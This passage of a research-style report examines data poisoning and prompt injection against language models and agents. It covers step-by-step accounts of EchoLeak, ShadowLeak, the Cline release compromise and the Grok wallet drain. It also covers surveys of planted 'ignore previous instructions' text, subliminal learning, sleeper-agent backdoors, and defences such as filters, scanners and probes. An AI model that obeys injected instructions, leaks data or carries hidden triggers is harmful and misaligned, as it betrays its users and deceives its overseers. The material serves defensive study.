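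Differential privacy, the standard defence, limits how much any single record can affect a model by capping the record's influence on each update and adding random noise. A number gives the strength of the guarantee, with lower values meaning more protection and infinity meaning none. Tramèr and colleagues expected this defence to stop their attack because poisoning can't raise a record's influence above the cap.

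Al Mamun and colleagues say they got around differential privacy by measuring the model's loss on many candidate numbers and looking for a sharp dip. But the true number ranked first only in runs where the privacy bound was infinite, which means the models had no formal protection. With the strongest guarantee they tested, it ranked in the top 100 candidates but not the top 50, and that model was much worse at predicting text. In every run, the attacker controlled part of the training process as well as some data. The experiment is good evidence that a little noise is not enough, but it does not show that an attacker who only adds data can defeat differential privacy.

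These attacks mostly concern people who contribute to fine-tuning, rather than strangers who comment on a recipe. Some evidence suggests that poisoned pretraining data matters too. Furukawa and Oprea cite a 2024 study in which it made a model leak more personal information from its later fine-tuning data.

### EchoLeak

An attacker can get secrets much faster through a prompt, because there is no training run to wait for. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an outsider steal a company's private data by sending one email. Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. Outsiders can't query it, but they can add to the data it uses by emailing an employee.

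Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack in detail. In general terms, it worked as follows:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business. Its instructions seemed to address the employee, so Microsoft's injection detector did not flag them.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
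3. Following the email's instructions, Copilot put sensitive information from its context into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image. The request went through a trusted Microsoft service to the attacker's server, carrying the information in the address.

The employee had to use Copilot, but didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attacker couldn't know what the employee would ask. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the discoverers wrote a long email covering several common workplace topics, so that Copilot would retrieve part of it for many different questions. This is the same approach as the spammer's dictionary. Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including earlier messages in the chat and the files it had fetched.

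Aim Labs, the research group that Ravia led, built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to install anything. Microsoft and Aim Labs made it public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft said it knew of no case where the flaw had been used against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

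Researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, but the victim had to click a link for that attack to work. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. A similar flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user connected it to Gmail. OpenAI's servers sent out the stolen data, so the user's browser and employer might have had no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

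### Three conditions for theft

The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", described what these cases have in common. An agent is open to theft, according to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, if it combines three things:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to send data out.

The third condition is easy to meet. In one attack on GitHub, an agent read a hostile report that anyone could have filed, fetched data from a private project, and published it in a public one, where the attacker could read it. Willison was writing about agents, but the training attacks fit the pattern too. The training set contains both private records and the attacker's examples, and the trained model's answers reveal the private data.

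According to lecture slides from UT Austin, if you "remove any one" of the three conditions, "the attack dies". This is true of EchoLeak. If Copilot had not been able to read internal data, the attacker would have had little to steal. If it had ignored outside emails, it would never have received the attacker's instructions. If the image had not loaded, the secret would have stayed in an answer that only the employee could see. Willison notes that companies have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data gets out.

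In practice, it is hard to be sure that a condition is absent. Microsoft had blocked the obvious ways to send data out of Copilot, but Aim Labs found another through a service that Microsoft trusted. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes an attack in which hidden instructions in a spreadsheet affected only the text that a model returned. The command-line program displaying that text then leaked data through an internet address lookup, so the model never had to call a tool that sends data. An agent that does research on the web has to make web requests. *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that an attacker can route stolen data through legitimate sites, and reports that the agent's final answer looked harmless in 95 per cent of its successful attacks.

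Untrusted content can also affect an agent without appearing in the current session. An agent might read a hostile page while it has no private data, save a note from it, and load that note a week later when it does have private data. The hostile instruction can also be in the model's weights. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained agents to look up a user's stored details and send them out disguised as a search whenever the user mentioned certain ordinary topics. Their attacker distributes the whole model, which a write-without-read attacker can't do. But Hu and colleagues planted a malicious command using pretraining data alone, so an agent's training data counts as untrusted content too.

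Removing private data or the means of sending it out does not stop an attacker who wants to change or destroy something. For example, the recipe comment that added lemons to a calendar needed neither. The table shows which attacks remain possible if a designer completely removes one condition.

| Attack | No private data | No untrusted content, including in training and memory | No way to send data out |
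|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a file | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Adding a false calendar entry | possible | stopped | possible |
| Deleting files | possible, if the agent can delete what it can't read | stopped | possible |
| Putting a false claim in an answer | possible | stopped | possible |

Data theft may not be the most common danger. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) lists 48 injections for testing agents and classes only 10 of them as data theft. Others cancel calendar entries, remove political content or make an agent skip security checks in its code.

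In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison acknowledged that his three conditions cover only theft. He welcomed Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which widens the third condition from sending data to also include making changes. But he soon added a correction. Meta's diagram marked an agent as safe if it had untrusted input and could make changes but had no access to private data or sensitive systems, and Willison pointed out that such an agent can still do harm.

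## Has this been done outside the laboratory?

Outsiders have planted text aimed at AI systems on thousands of web pages and in emails. A few such attacks have clearly affected products in public use, and at least one cost a victim money. But nobody has publicly confirmed that an attacker planted a backdoor in a leading commercial model by poisoning its pretraining data.

Reports of real attacks often mix three kinds of evidence. Finding hostile text outside the laboratory proves only that someone tried an attack. Showing that the text affected a deployed product proves that the attack can work. Confirmed harm requires a victim, such as a person whose money or files an attacker stole. A case can have one kind of evidence without the others. For example, researchers proved that EchoLeak worked on a real Microsoft product, but Microsoft knew of no attack on its customers.

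### Searching 1.2 billion web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions". They searched for these phrases in 1.2 billion pages, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive. They then checked the matches, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases.

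Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems. They appeared on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The researchers found another 3,312 instructions, for a total of 15,387, through Censys and Shodan, which catalogue computers connected to the internet. The total can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers searched Censys and Shodan specifically for pages containing the phrases.

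Website operators wrote 80.6 per cent of the injections in the Common Crawl part. People who supply content to a platform, such as employers posting job advertisements, wrote 17.6 per cent. Users' posts, such as a stranger's comment on a recipe page, accounted for only 1.8 per cent, although Common Crawl omits most social media, where many strangers post. A website operator can also be a write-without-read attacker, because they control their own page but can't see the model that reads it.

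The injections were very repetitive. The researchers grouped them into 363 templates, of which 54 accounted for 95 per cent of cases. The most common, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Some templates were common only because one or two websites used them on every page. Many injections were also long-lived. The researchers found copies of some of the Common Crawl pages from a year earlier, and 65.8 per cent of those pages already contained an injection.

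### Jokes and defences

Most of the people who wrote these injections don't seem to have been trying to steal anything. The table shows the apparent purposes of all 15,387 injections. The numbers add up to more than the total because some injections had several purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | print the word "cabbage" five million times |
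| Protect content or personal details | 4,093 | do not train on this website |
| Identify bots | 3,096 | begin an AI-written job application with a phrase that reveals its origin |
| Unclear | 2,632 | drop earlier instructions and do some other task |
| Promote something | 1,521 | give a product only positive reviews |
| Steal data | 13 | reveal the system prompt |

Khodayari and colleagues classify content protection and bot identification as defensive. Some of the disruptive text may be defensive too. One example combines the request for random numbers with a warning to companies that train models on the site. About 87 per cent of the injections were invisible to ordinary visitors, but this doesn't prove bad intent, because many were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, which is a natural place for a message to a machine.

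The keyword search can miss instructions in other languages, disguised wording and text inside images. It also can't find an injection that a website shows only to AI agents while sending Common Crawl a harmless page. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound. They found that 99 per cent of the injections were attempts to replace the model's task, but this partly reflects the phrases they searched for. The search would not match a false statement that contains no command, and such statements were the hardest for detectors to catch in the laboratory tests of agent memory.

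Google searched several Common Crawl archives in a similar way and published its results in April 2026. It too found mostly pranks, promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, including one page that tried to lure them to a second page that never finished loading. Attempts at data theft were few and simple. Malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no underlying counts, so the increase could represent very few pages. Google sells AI and security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

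### How often models obeyed

To find out whether the injections worked, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different ones at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. They gave each model every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 tests, and checked each answer by hand.

| Format of the page | Model followed the injection | Model failed to answer properly |
|---|---|---|
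| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Compliance was highest, at 8 per cent, when the smallest models received plain text. It fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent overall in the formats that kept the page's structure. Structure can show a model that a passage is a hidden element or a comment in the code, but in plain text the passage looks like part of the article.

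The HTML and full-response figures are a little too low, because some pages were too long for the models to process. Excluding those failures raises the rates to about 1.4 per cent for HTML and 0.3 per cent for full responses, still well below the rate for plain text. In six tests, a model's output warned about the injection but still followed the injected instructions.

These tests used the researchers' own copies of the pages and involved only summaries, so they don't show an effect on a deployed system. An agent with tools might do better or worse, and it could carry out instructions that a summariser can't, such as deleting files.

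### Attempts to make money

Security companies reported more purposeful attacks in 2026. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as documentation for Python software. Its operator filled it with search terms so that an agent seeking help with a programming error would find it. Hidden text presented a $3 licence as the solution and explained how to pay. Zscaler, which sells protection against such attacks, found ten code repositories that linked to similar websites.

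Zscaler then built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit. Four of the 26 models it tried made the payment, though no real money was used. These results come from a laboratory test, although Zscaler calls them "measurable real-world impact". The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, none matched the small amount the site requested. The site also accepted cards and showed its payment request to human visitors, so it may have had victims, but nobody has identified an agent that paid outside the test.

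Zscaler's report documents hostile text outside the laboratory, but no confirmed harm. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), makes a stronger claim about the same case, listing "financial losses" among the results.

Zscaler also found a fake version of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text describing it as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they also had the real site as a source. Without the real site, one model accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other sources, and another accepted it when it was the only source.

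Phishing emails can target a person and their AI assistant at the same time. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an October campaign analysed by Barracuda, which sells email security. The emails carried a password-protected attachment for the person to open and hidden text that could lead an assistant to describe the message as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The article mentions no victim and no assistant that obeyed the hidden text, so this too is evidence only of hostile text.

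### Companies that want assistants to remember them

Legitimate businesses have tried similar methods. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, including food and recipe sites. Many of the links were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

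Unlike text hidden in a web page, the request reaches the model as the user's own message, so a model trained to rank instructions by source is more likely to follow it. Free software for making such buttons was already available, and its promoters described it as a way to improve a website's visibility in AI answers.

Microsoft, which sells both an assistant and security products, demonstrated the method with an invented website, which a popular assistant saved as a trusted source. This is some evidence that the method can affect a deployed system. But Microsoft did not measure whether the 31 companies got into any user's assistant memory or changed any recommendations. It says the method's effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier results.

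If such a request does work, the recipe site's owner could also unintentionally make the stranger's comment more persuasive to the assistant. Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a website may also trust the comments on it.

The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), another AI-generated entry, says that more than 50 companies were involved. That figure seems to be the number of prompts rather than companies.

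### Stolen cryptocurrency and an unauthorised release

The clearest financial loss involved Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In May 2026, a user posted a message in Morse code that led Grok and a linked trading bot, Bankrbot, to transfer 3 billion cryptocurrency tokens from a wallet. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database lists news reports with similar figures. The attack caused confirmed harm through a deployed system, but the attacker was using a public chatbot and could read its replies.

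Another case began with a form that anyone could fill in. Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, used Anthropic's Claude to sort problem reports on the code-hosting site GitHub and let it run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains how an attacker could exploit this:

1. The attacker files a report with instructions in its title, and Claude runs the attacker's commands.
2. The commands place altered files in temporary storage that Cline's other automated jobs share.
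3. The job that prepares Cline's nightly release loads those files and runs the attacker's code.
4. That job has access to the credentials for publishing Cline's software, so the attacker can steal them.

This let an attacker who could only submit a report obtain a secret. Security researcher Adnan Khan told Cline about the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't fix it until he made it public on 9 February. When Cline replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active.

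On 17 February, someone used the remaining credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source assistant from the earlier memory experiments. That version stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads, which may differ from the number of affected machines.

The unauthorised release certainly happened, but the role of prompt injection is slightly less certain. Cline presents the flaw as the explanation but doesn't explicitly say that the thief used it, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that an unknown person "reportedly" did. Cline considers the harm to users low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and nobody took their data. Someone with the same credential could have distributed malicious software instead.

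### The Pravda network

Pravda is a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Yet one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to figures that The Decoder cites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, had already warned that the network seemed to be targeting chatbots rather than people.

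In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that it had asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33 per cent of their answers. Developers might have trained their models on Pravda's articles, or the chatbots might have found the articles through a web search when asked.

Many retellings assume training was responsible. The Alliance for Securing Democracy states as fact that Pravda's articles enter the training data of major chatbots. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) makes the same claim in its headline, but quotes NewsGuard as saying the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning search results.

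*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) favours the search explanation. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. If Pravda invents a story and nobody else discusses it, a search for that story will mostly return Pravda's pages. The attacker has to outrank only the few other pages that match the search, just as a planted text in a document store competes only with the few texts that match the same question.

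The researchers, working from Manchester and Bern, put 13 prompts to four chatbots. UTS (2025) reports that only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation websites. NewsGuard's figure was 33 per cent, but the two studies used different questions and chatbots, so the difference doesn't show that either figure is wrong. The later study was also small, and neither result shows what was in the models' training data.

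The timing also favours search as the explanation. Some of the false stories in NewsGuard's report dated from as late as February 2025, only weeks before the report came out. A model that had finished training before a story appeared could not have learned it from its training data.

Training could still have contributed. Pravda published far more documents than researchers have needed to plant preferences in small models, although later training removed much of the effect in those models. Riddle Russia also says that Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, found links to the network in Wikipedia articles, another possible route into training data. Repeating the questions on the same model with search turned off would help to distinguish the effect of training from that of search.

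The evidence so far shows that Pravda's articles affected deployed chatbots, most likely through search. It doesn't show an effect through training. Whether the articles act through search or training affects what a developer should do, because a chatbot company can remove a website from its search results immediately, but removing something a model has learned may require more training. These studies did not measure whether the chatbots' answers changed anyone's beliefs.

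### No confirmed pretraining backdoor

As of December 2026, no public report confirms a malicious pretraining backdoor in a deployed frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). But there is evidence that people try to get bad data into training sets. Poison Fountain openly offers faulty code to crawlers, and a Nepenthes page reached a released training set. Neither case shows that a deployed model learned a hidden behaviour.

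This lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no such backdoor exists. Leading developers keep most of their training data private, and standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor in the experiment with malicious agent commands.

However, attackers have practical reasons to prefer other methods. Someone who poisons pretraining data may wait months for a model that never learns the backdoor, with no way to check progress. The attack on Grok produced a payment without any training run.

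## Can defenders find hostile data before or after training?

Defenders can often catch crude poison, such as a strange trigger word repeated across many examples, but no known method reliably catches fluent text that resembles the rest of the data. A developer can inspect the data before training, change the training method so that poison has less effect, or examine the finished model. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) notes that each approach reduces accuracy somewhat. Filtering leaves less data to learn from, robust training departs from methods developers have tuned for accuracy, and repairing a poisoned model can remove parts it needs.

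### Copies, bad writing and odd examples

Inspection usually includes deduplication. One program hashes every document and keeps only one per hash, and others find near-copies by comparing short runs of words. An attacker who posts 250 identical pages may therefore get only one into the training set. The same comment under 250 different recipes would survive a comparison of whole pages, though perhaps not of paragraphs. Varied wording, like that of the declarations Hu and colleagues used, gets past both comparisons.

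Quality filters remove spam, gibberish and badly written pages, but they don't check whether a text is true and rarely flag a single planted comment.

A third kind of program searches for unusual examples. The simplest compares how often each word appears in the new data and in a trusted collection. A more complex method, spectral signatures, records a model's internal activity for each example, finds the direction in which the examples differ most, and discards those that lie furthest along it. This can work because examples with the same trigger tend to affect the model similarly.

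Geiping and colleagues point out that these filters assume only a small part of the data is poisoned, and that an attacker can use the same measure of oddity to create examples that score as normal. A write-without-read attacker can't see a private filter's scores, but may not need to if the poison is ordinary prose.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested how well filters handle such prose. They told a "teacher" model to feel warmly about a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while it gave short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed any liking for it. The remaining answers looked like a data set for teaching concise writing. One defined an API as "a software intermediary".

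The researchers ran two filters on this data and on a standard backdoor data set with an odd trigger word. One filter compared word frequencies, and the other used a language model to judge the examples. For the last row of the table, they gave the filters inside information, such as a full description of the attack.

| Data set | Poison caught by word frequency | Poison caught by the model judge |
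|---|---|---|
| Standard backdoor with an odd trigger word | 100% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer, filters with inside information | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

Without inside information, the filters also flagged 3.6 and 7.8 per cent of a clean data set, so they flagged this poison no more often than clean data. GPT-4.1 trained on data filtered by the informed judge still named the target as its favourite in 22 to 66 per cent of answers, depending on the target. Models trained on clean data almost never did. Paraphrasing every answer with another model weakened the effect for some targets but did not stop it.

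However, every example in these main data sets was poisoned. The effect also depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, whereas the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied depended on the number. Training on 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. This attack is a realistic threat from someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning data set, but much less so from a stranger who posts comments.

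### A preference hidden in numbers

Phantom Transfer builds on subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
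2. They discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining numbers without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal. In successful runs, it names cats much more often than before.

A person could read all of these numbers without finding anything about cats. The preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses, and the change is visible only across many examples. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping only how often each number appeared. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in versions of a small model, Pythia-160M, but only 5 to 36 per cent in larger OLMo models, so frequency does not fully explain the effect.

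The theory that Cloud and colleagues proposed requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Training the student to produce numbers more like the teacher's then also tends to make its other preferences more like the teacher's. When the researchers trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, an unrelated model, the effect nearly disappeared. An attacker could build a teacher from the same starting weights if a company fine-tuned a public model, but probably not if the company kept its starting model private.

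Tang and colleagues have since shown that the condition is not strict. When teacher and student were the same model, in 97 per cent of runs the student's preference rose above that of every comparison student trained on neutral numbers, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, this happened in 19 per cent of runs, with a median increase of only 0.8 points. Phantom Transfer worked much better between unrelated models, perhaps because prose can carry associations that many models share.

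The number version is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that the effect usually weakened or vanished if the student's system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. It also vanished when they updated all the student's weights instead of training a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues did produce the effect in Pythia-160M by updating all the weights.

### Training against home-made poison

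A developer who can't find the poison can try to make the model less sensitive to it. Geiping and colleagues do this for image classifiers by creating poison during training. Their program splits each batch of images in two and runs a known attack that alters one part to make the model misclassify the other. It then trains the model on both parts with their correct labels. Over many batches, the model learns to resist that kind of manipulation.

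The method remained effective against attackers who knew about it, and it reduced accuracy less than differential privacy, which also limits the influence of individual examples. But the developer has to assume a limit on how much an attacker can alter each image. That assumption fits an attacker who makes slight changes to existing pictures, but not a stranger who writes a whole web page.

### Contributions that the server cannot read

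In federated learning, many devices train one model without sending their data to a central server. For example, the server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone trains it on its owner's messages and returns only the changes to the weights. The server averages these changes and repeats the process.

The changes can still reveal private information, so developers often add secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only their total. Suppose that three phones want to send the numbers 2, 3 and 7. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds and the other subtracts:

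- phone A sends 2 + 50 + 10 = 62
- phone B sends 3 − 50 + 20 = −27
- phone C sends 7 − 20 − 10 = −23

The total is 12, the same as 2 + 3 + 7, but none of the three messages reveals the number behind it. This protects the phones' owners, but it also stops the server from checking whether any phone sent something hostile. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) states that secure aggregation protects confidentiality but does nothing to stop hostile updates.

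*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that one participant can replace most of the shared model with their own version. If a server averages 100 updates, the participant can multiply their own by 100 to cancel out the averaging. In a simulated system with 80,000 participants that predicted the next word of a message, eight attackers were enough to make the model complete the chosen sentences with the attackers' word half the time. Attackers who only poisoned their own training data needed 400 participants for the same result. The eight attackers had more power than a write-without-read attacker, because they received the current model and controlled the training on their devices, but they could not see anyone else's data.

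Later designs restore some of the server's ability to check updates. *SAFELearning* (2021) puts participants into random groups and discloses part of each group's combined update, so the server can look for a group that differs from the others without reading any one person's contribution. In tests with 1,000 simulated users, this made the system much more resistant to backdoors.

*Armadillo* (2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each participant proves that their hidden update x is no larger than a limit B by showing that they know four whole numbers that satisfy

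B² = |x|² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²

Every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares, so if an update x is within the limit B, there are four whole numbers whose squares add up to B² − |x|². If the update is too large, this difference is negative and no such numbers exist. Enforcing the limit this way stops an attacker from multiplying an update by 100, but a small update can still be hostile.

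Small hostile updates are especially hard to stop when they come from many participants. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) tested defences that search for unusual updates. Two of them kept the attack success rate close to zero while clean participants were in the majority, but failed when many participants each had a little poisoned data. This could happen without any participant meaning harm if they all collected text from the same poisoned websites.

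### Letting 1,000 models vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to guarantee an answer without finding the poison at all. It works as follows:

1. A program uses a hash of each training example to assign it to one of k groups. The assignment depends only on that example, so adding one cannot move any other.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
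3. All k models classify each new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

A poisoned item goes into one group, so it can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which reduces the gap by two. Suppose that 1,000 models vote 620 to 380. The number of poisoned items that cannot change the answer is

(620 − 380) / 2 = 120

With 120 items, the vote could become 500 to 500. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed rule, so the guarantee covers exactly 120 items if the original answer wins a tie and 119 if it doesn't.

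The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned items contain, so the defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's method. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool a set of models trained on clean data.

Because the guarantee is a count rather than a percentage, a developer can compare it directly with the number of documents a backdoor needs, which Souly and colleagues found to be roughly fixed. A guarantee of 120 would not cover an attack with 250 documents, however much clean data the developer had.

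More models can give a larger guarantee, but each then trains on less data. The table shows the effect on two sets of small images. The third column gives the number of added or removed items at which the method could still guarantee a correct answer for half the test images.

| Images | Models | Items withstood | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
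| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| Animals and vehicles | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| Animals and vehicles | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| Animals and vehicles | 1,000 | none | 44.5% | 23.2% |

Digits are easy to learn from a few examples, so the combined vote of thousands of weak models can still be accurate. On the harder images, adding models lowered the accuracy and weakened the guarantee.

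Pretraining a large language model this way would be impractical. If the votes split 62 to 38, withstanding 250 poisoned documents would take about 2,100 models. With a training set of 10 trillion tokens, each model would train on fewer than 5 billion, less than the smallest model in the 72-model experiment did. The developer would also have to run all 2,100 models to answer one question. And because language models write free text, they would have no short list of answers to vote on unless the developer held a vote for every token.

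A variant is more promising where an attacker can change only labels, as a dishonest paid rater might. Each model trains on all the unlabelled data, which the developer must be able to trust, but on only a share of the labels. On the animal and vehicle pictures, 1,000 models trained this way were 89 per cent accurate, and for half the test images they could withstand 392 changed training labels.

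### Why a good test score proves little

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor that makes the model approve any application with a slight, secret change. None of the past applications contains that change, so the backdoor doesn't affect the test results.

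Adding more randomly chosen tests hardly helps. If a trigger appears once in a billion ordinary inputs, 100,000 such tests would have about a 0.01 per cent chance of including it. Even if they did, someone would have to notice that the answer was wrong.

Safety tests can also miss backdoors. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave harmfully only under certain conditions, such as when the system prompt gives a particular year. These models pass standard safety evaluations because the evaluations don't recreate those conditions.

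Asking a model about its preferences can reveal some planted behaviour. Draganov and colleagues directly questioned models trained to favour Ronald Reagan, and a judging model found something suspicious every time, compared with 30 per cent of the time for a clean model. This worked much less well on models that showed a preference only after a trigger.

### Searching the model for a trigger

A defender who has the model's weights can look for signs of a backdoor inside it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no advance information about the trigger or the behaviour:

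1. The scanner gives the model only the special markers that normally surround a chat message. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing examples from their poisoned training data.
2. It looks for strings that keep appearing in these responses.
3. It tests each string for two effects of a trigger. The model processes a trigger largely in isolation from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes unusually predictable.
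4. It ranks the strings as possible triggers.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate a backdoor.

AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed harmful response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms. In a harder test on six models with backdoors that produced insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most of them.

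The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data, which may be less likely when a few hundred documents are scattered through trillions of tokens. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner on a backdoor triggered by a topic instead of a fixed phrase, and found only weak signs of memorisation.

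The researchers' own method compares the suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They first train the public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the imitation never learns the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for places where the two models' internal activity differs.

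One test model recited Voldemort's lines whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. On prompts that triggered this, the difference between the two models was 204 standard deviations above its average for ordinary prompts. For a copy of a well-known sleeper agent, the difference was 15 standard deviations above that average. Prompts merely related to the trigger also produced larger differences than usual, which gives a defender a starting point in searching for the trigger.

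A defender wouldn't have the trigger, so the researchers also ranked 518 groups of everyday prompts by the size of the difference. The top ten places in the ranking scored between 0.30 and 0.80 for eight backdoored models, where 1 means that the most relevant groups are all at the top. A random order would score about 0.01 or 0.02. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, so the result depends on a defender's prompts covering the right subjects.

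Defenders can also use probes to monitor a model while people use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained simple probes without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The probes distinguished triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99 times out of 100.

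A company can't work out from that figure how many false alarms to expect. If a probe flagged 1 per cent of normal requests and only one request in a million contained a trigger, the company would have to check about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. Finding a trigger's internal signal also doesn't necessarily disable the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified triggered prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the internal features that detected the trigger did not always control the response.

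### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

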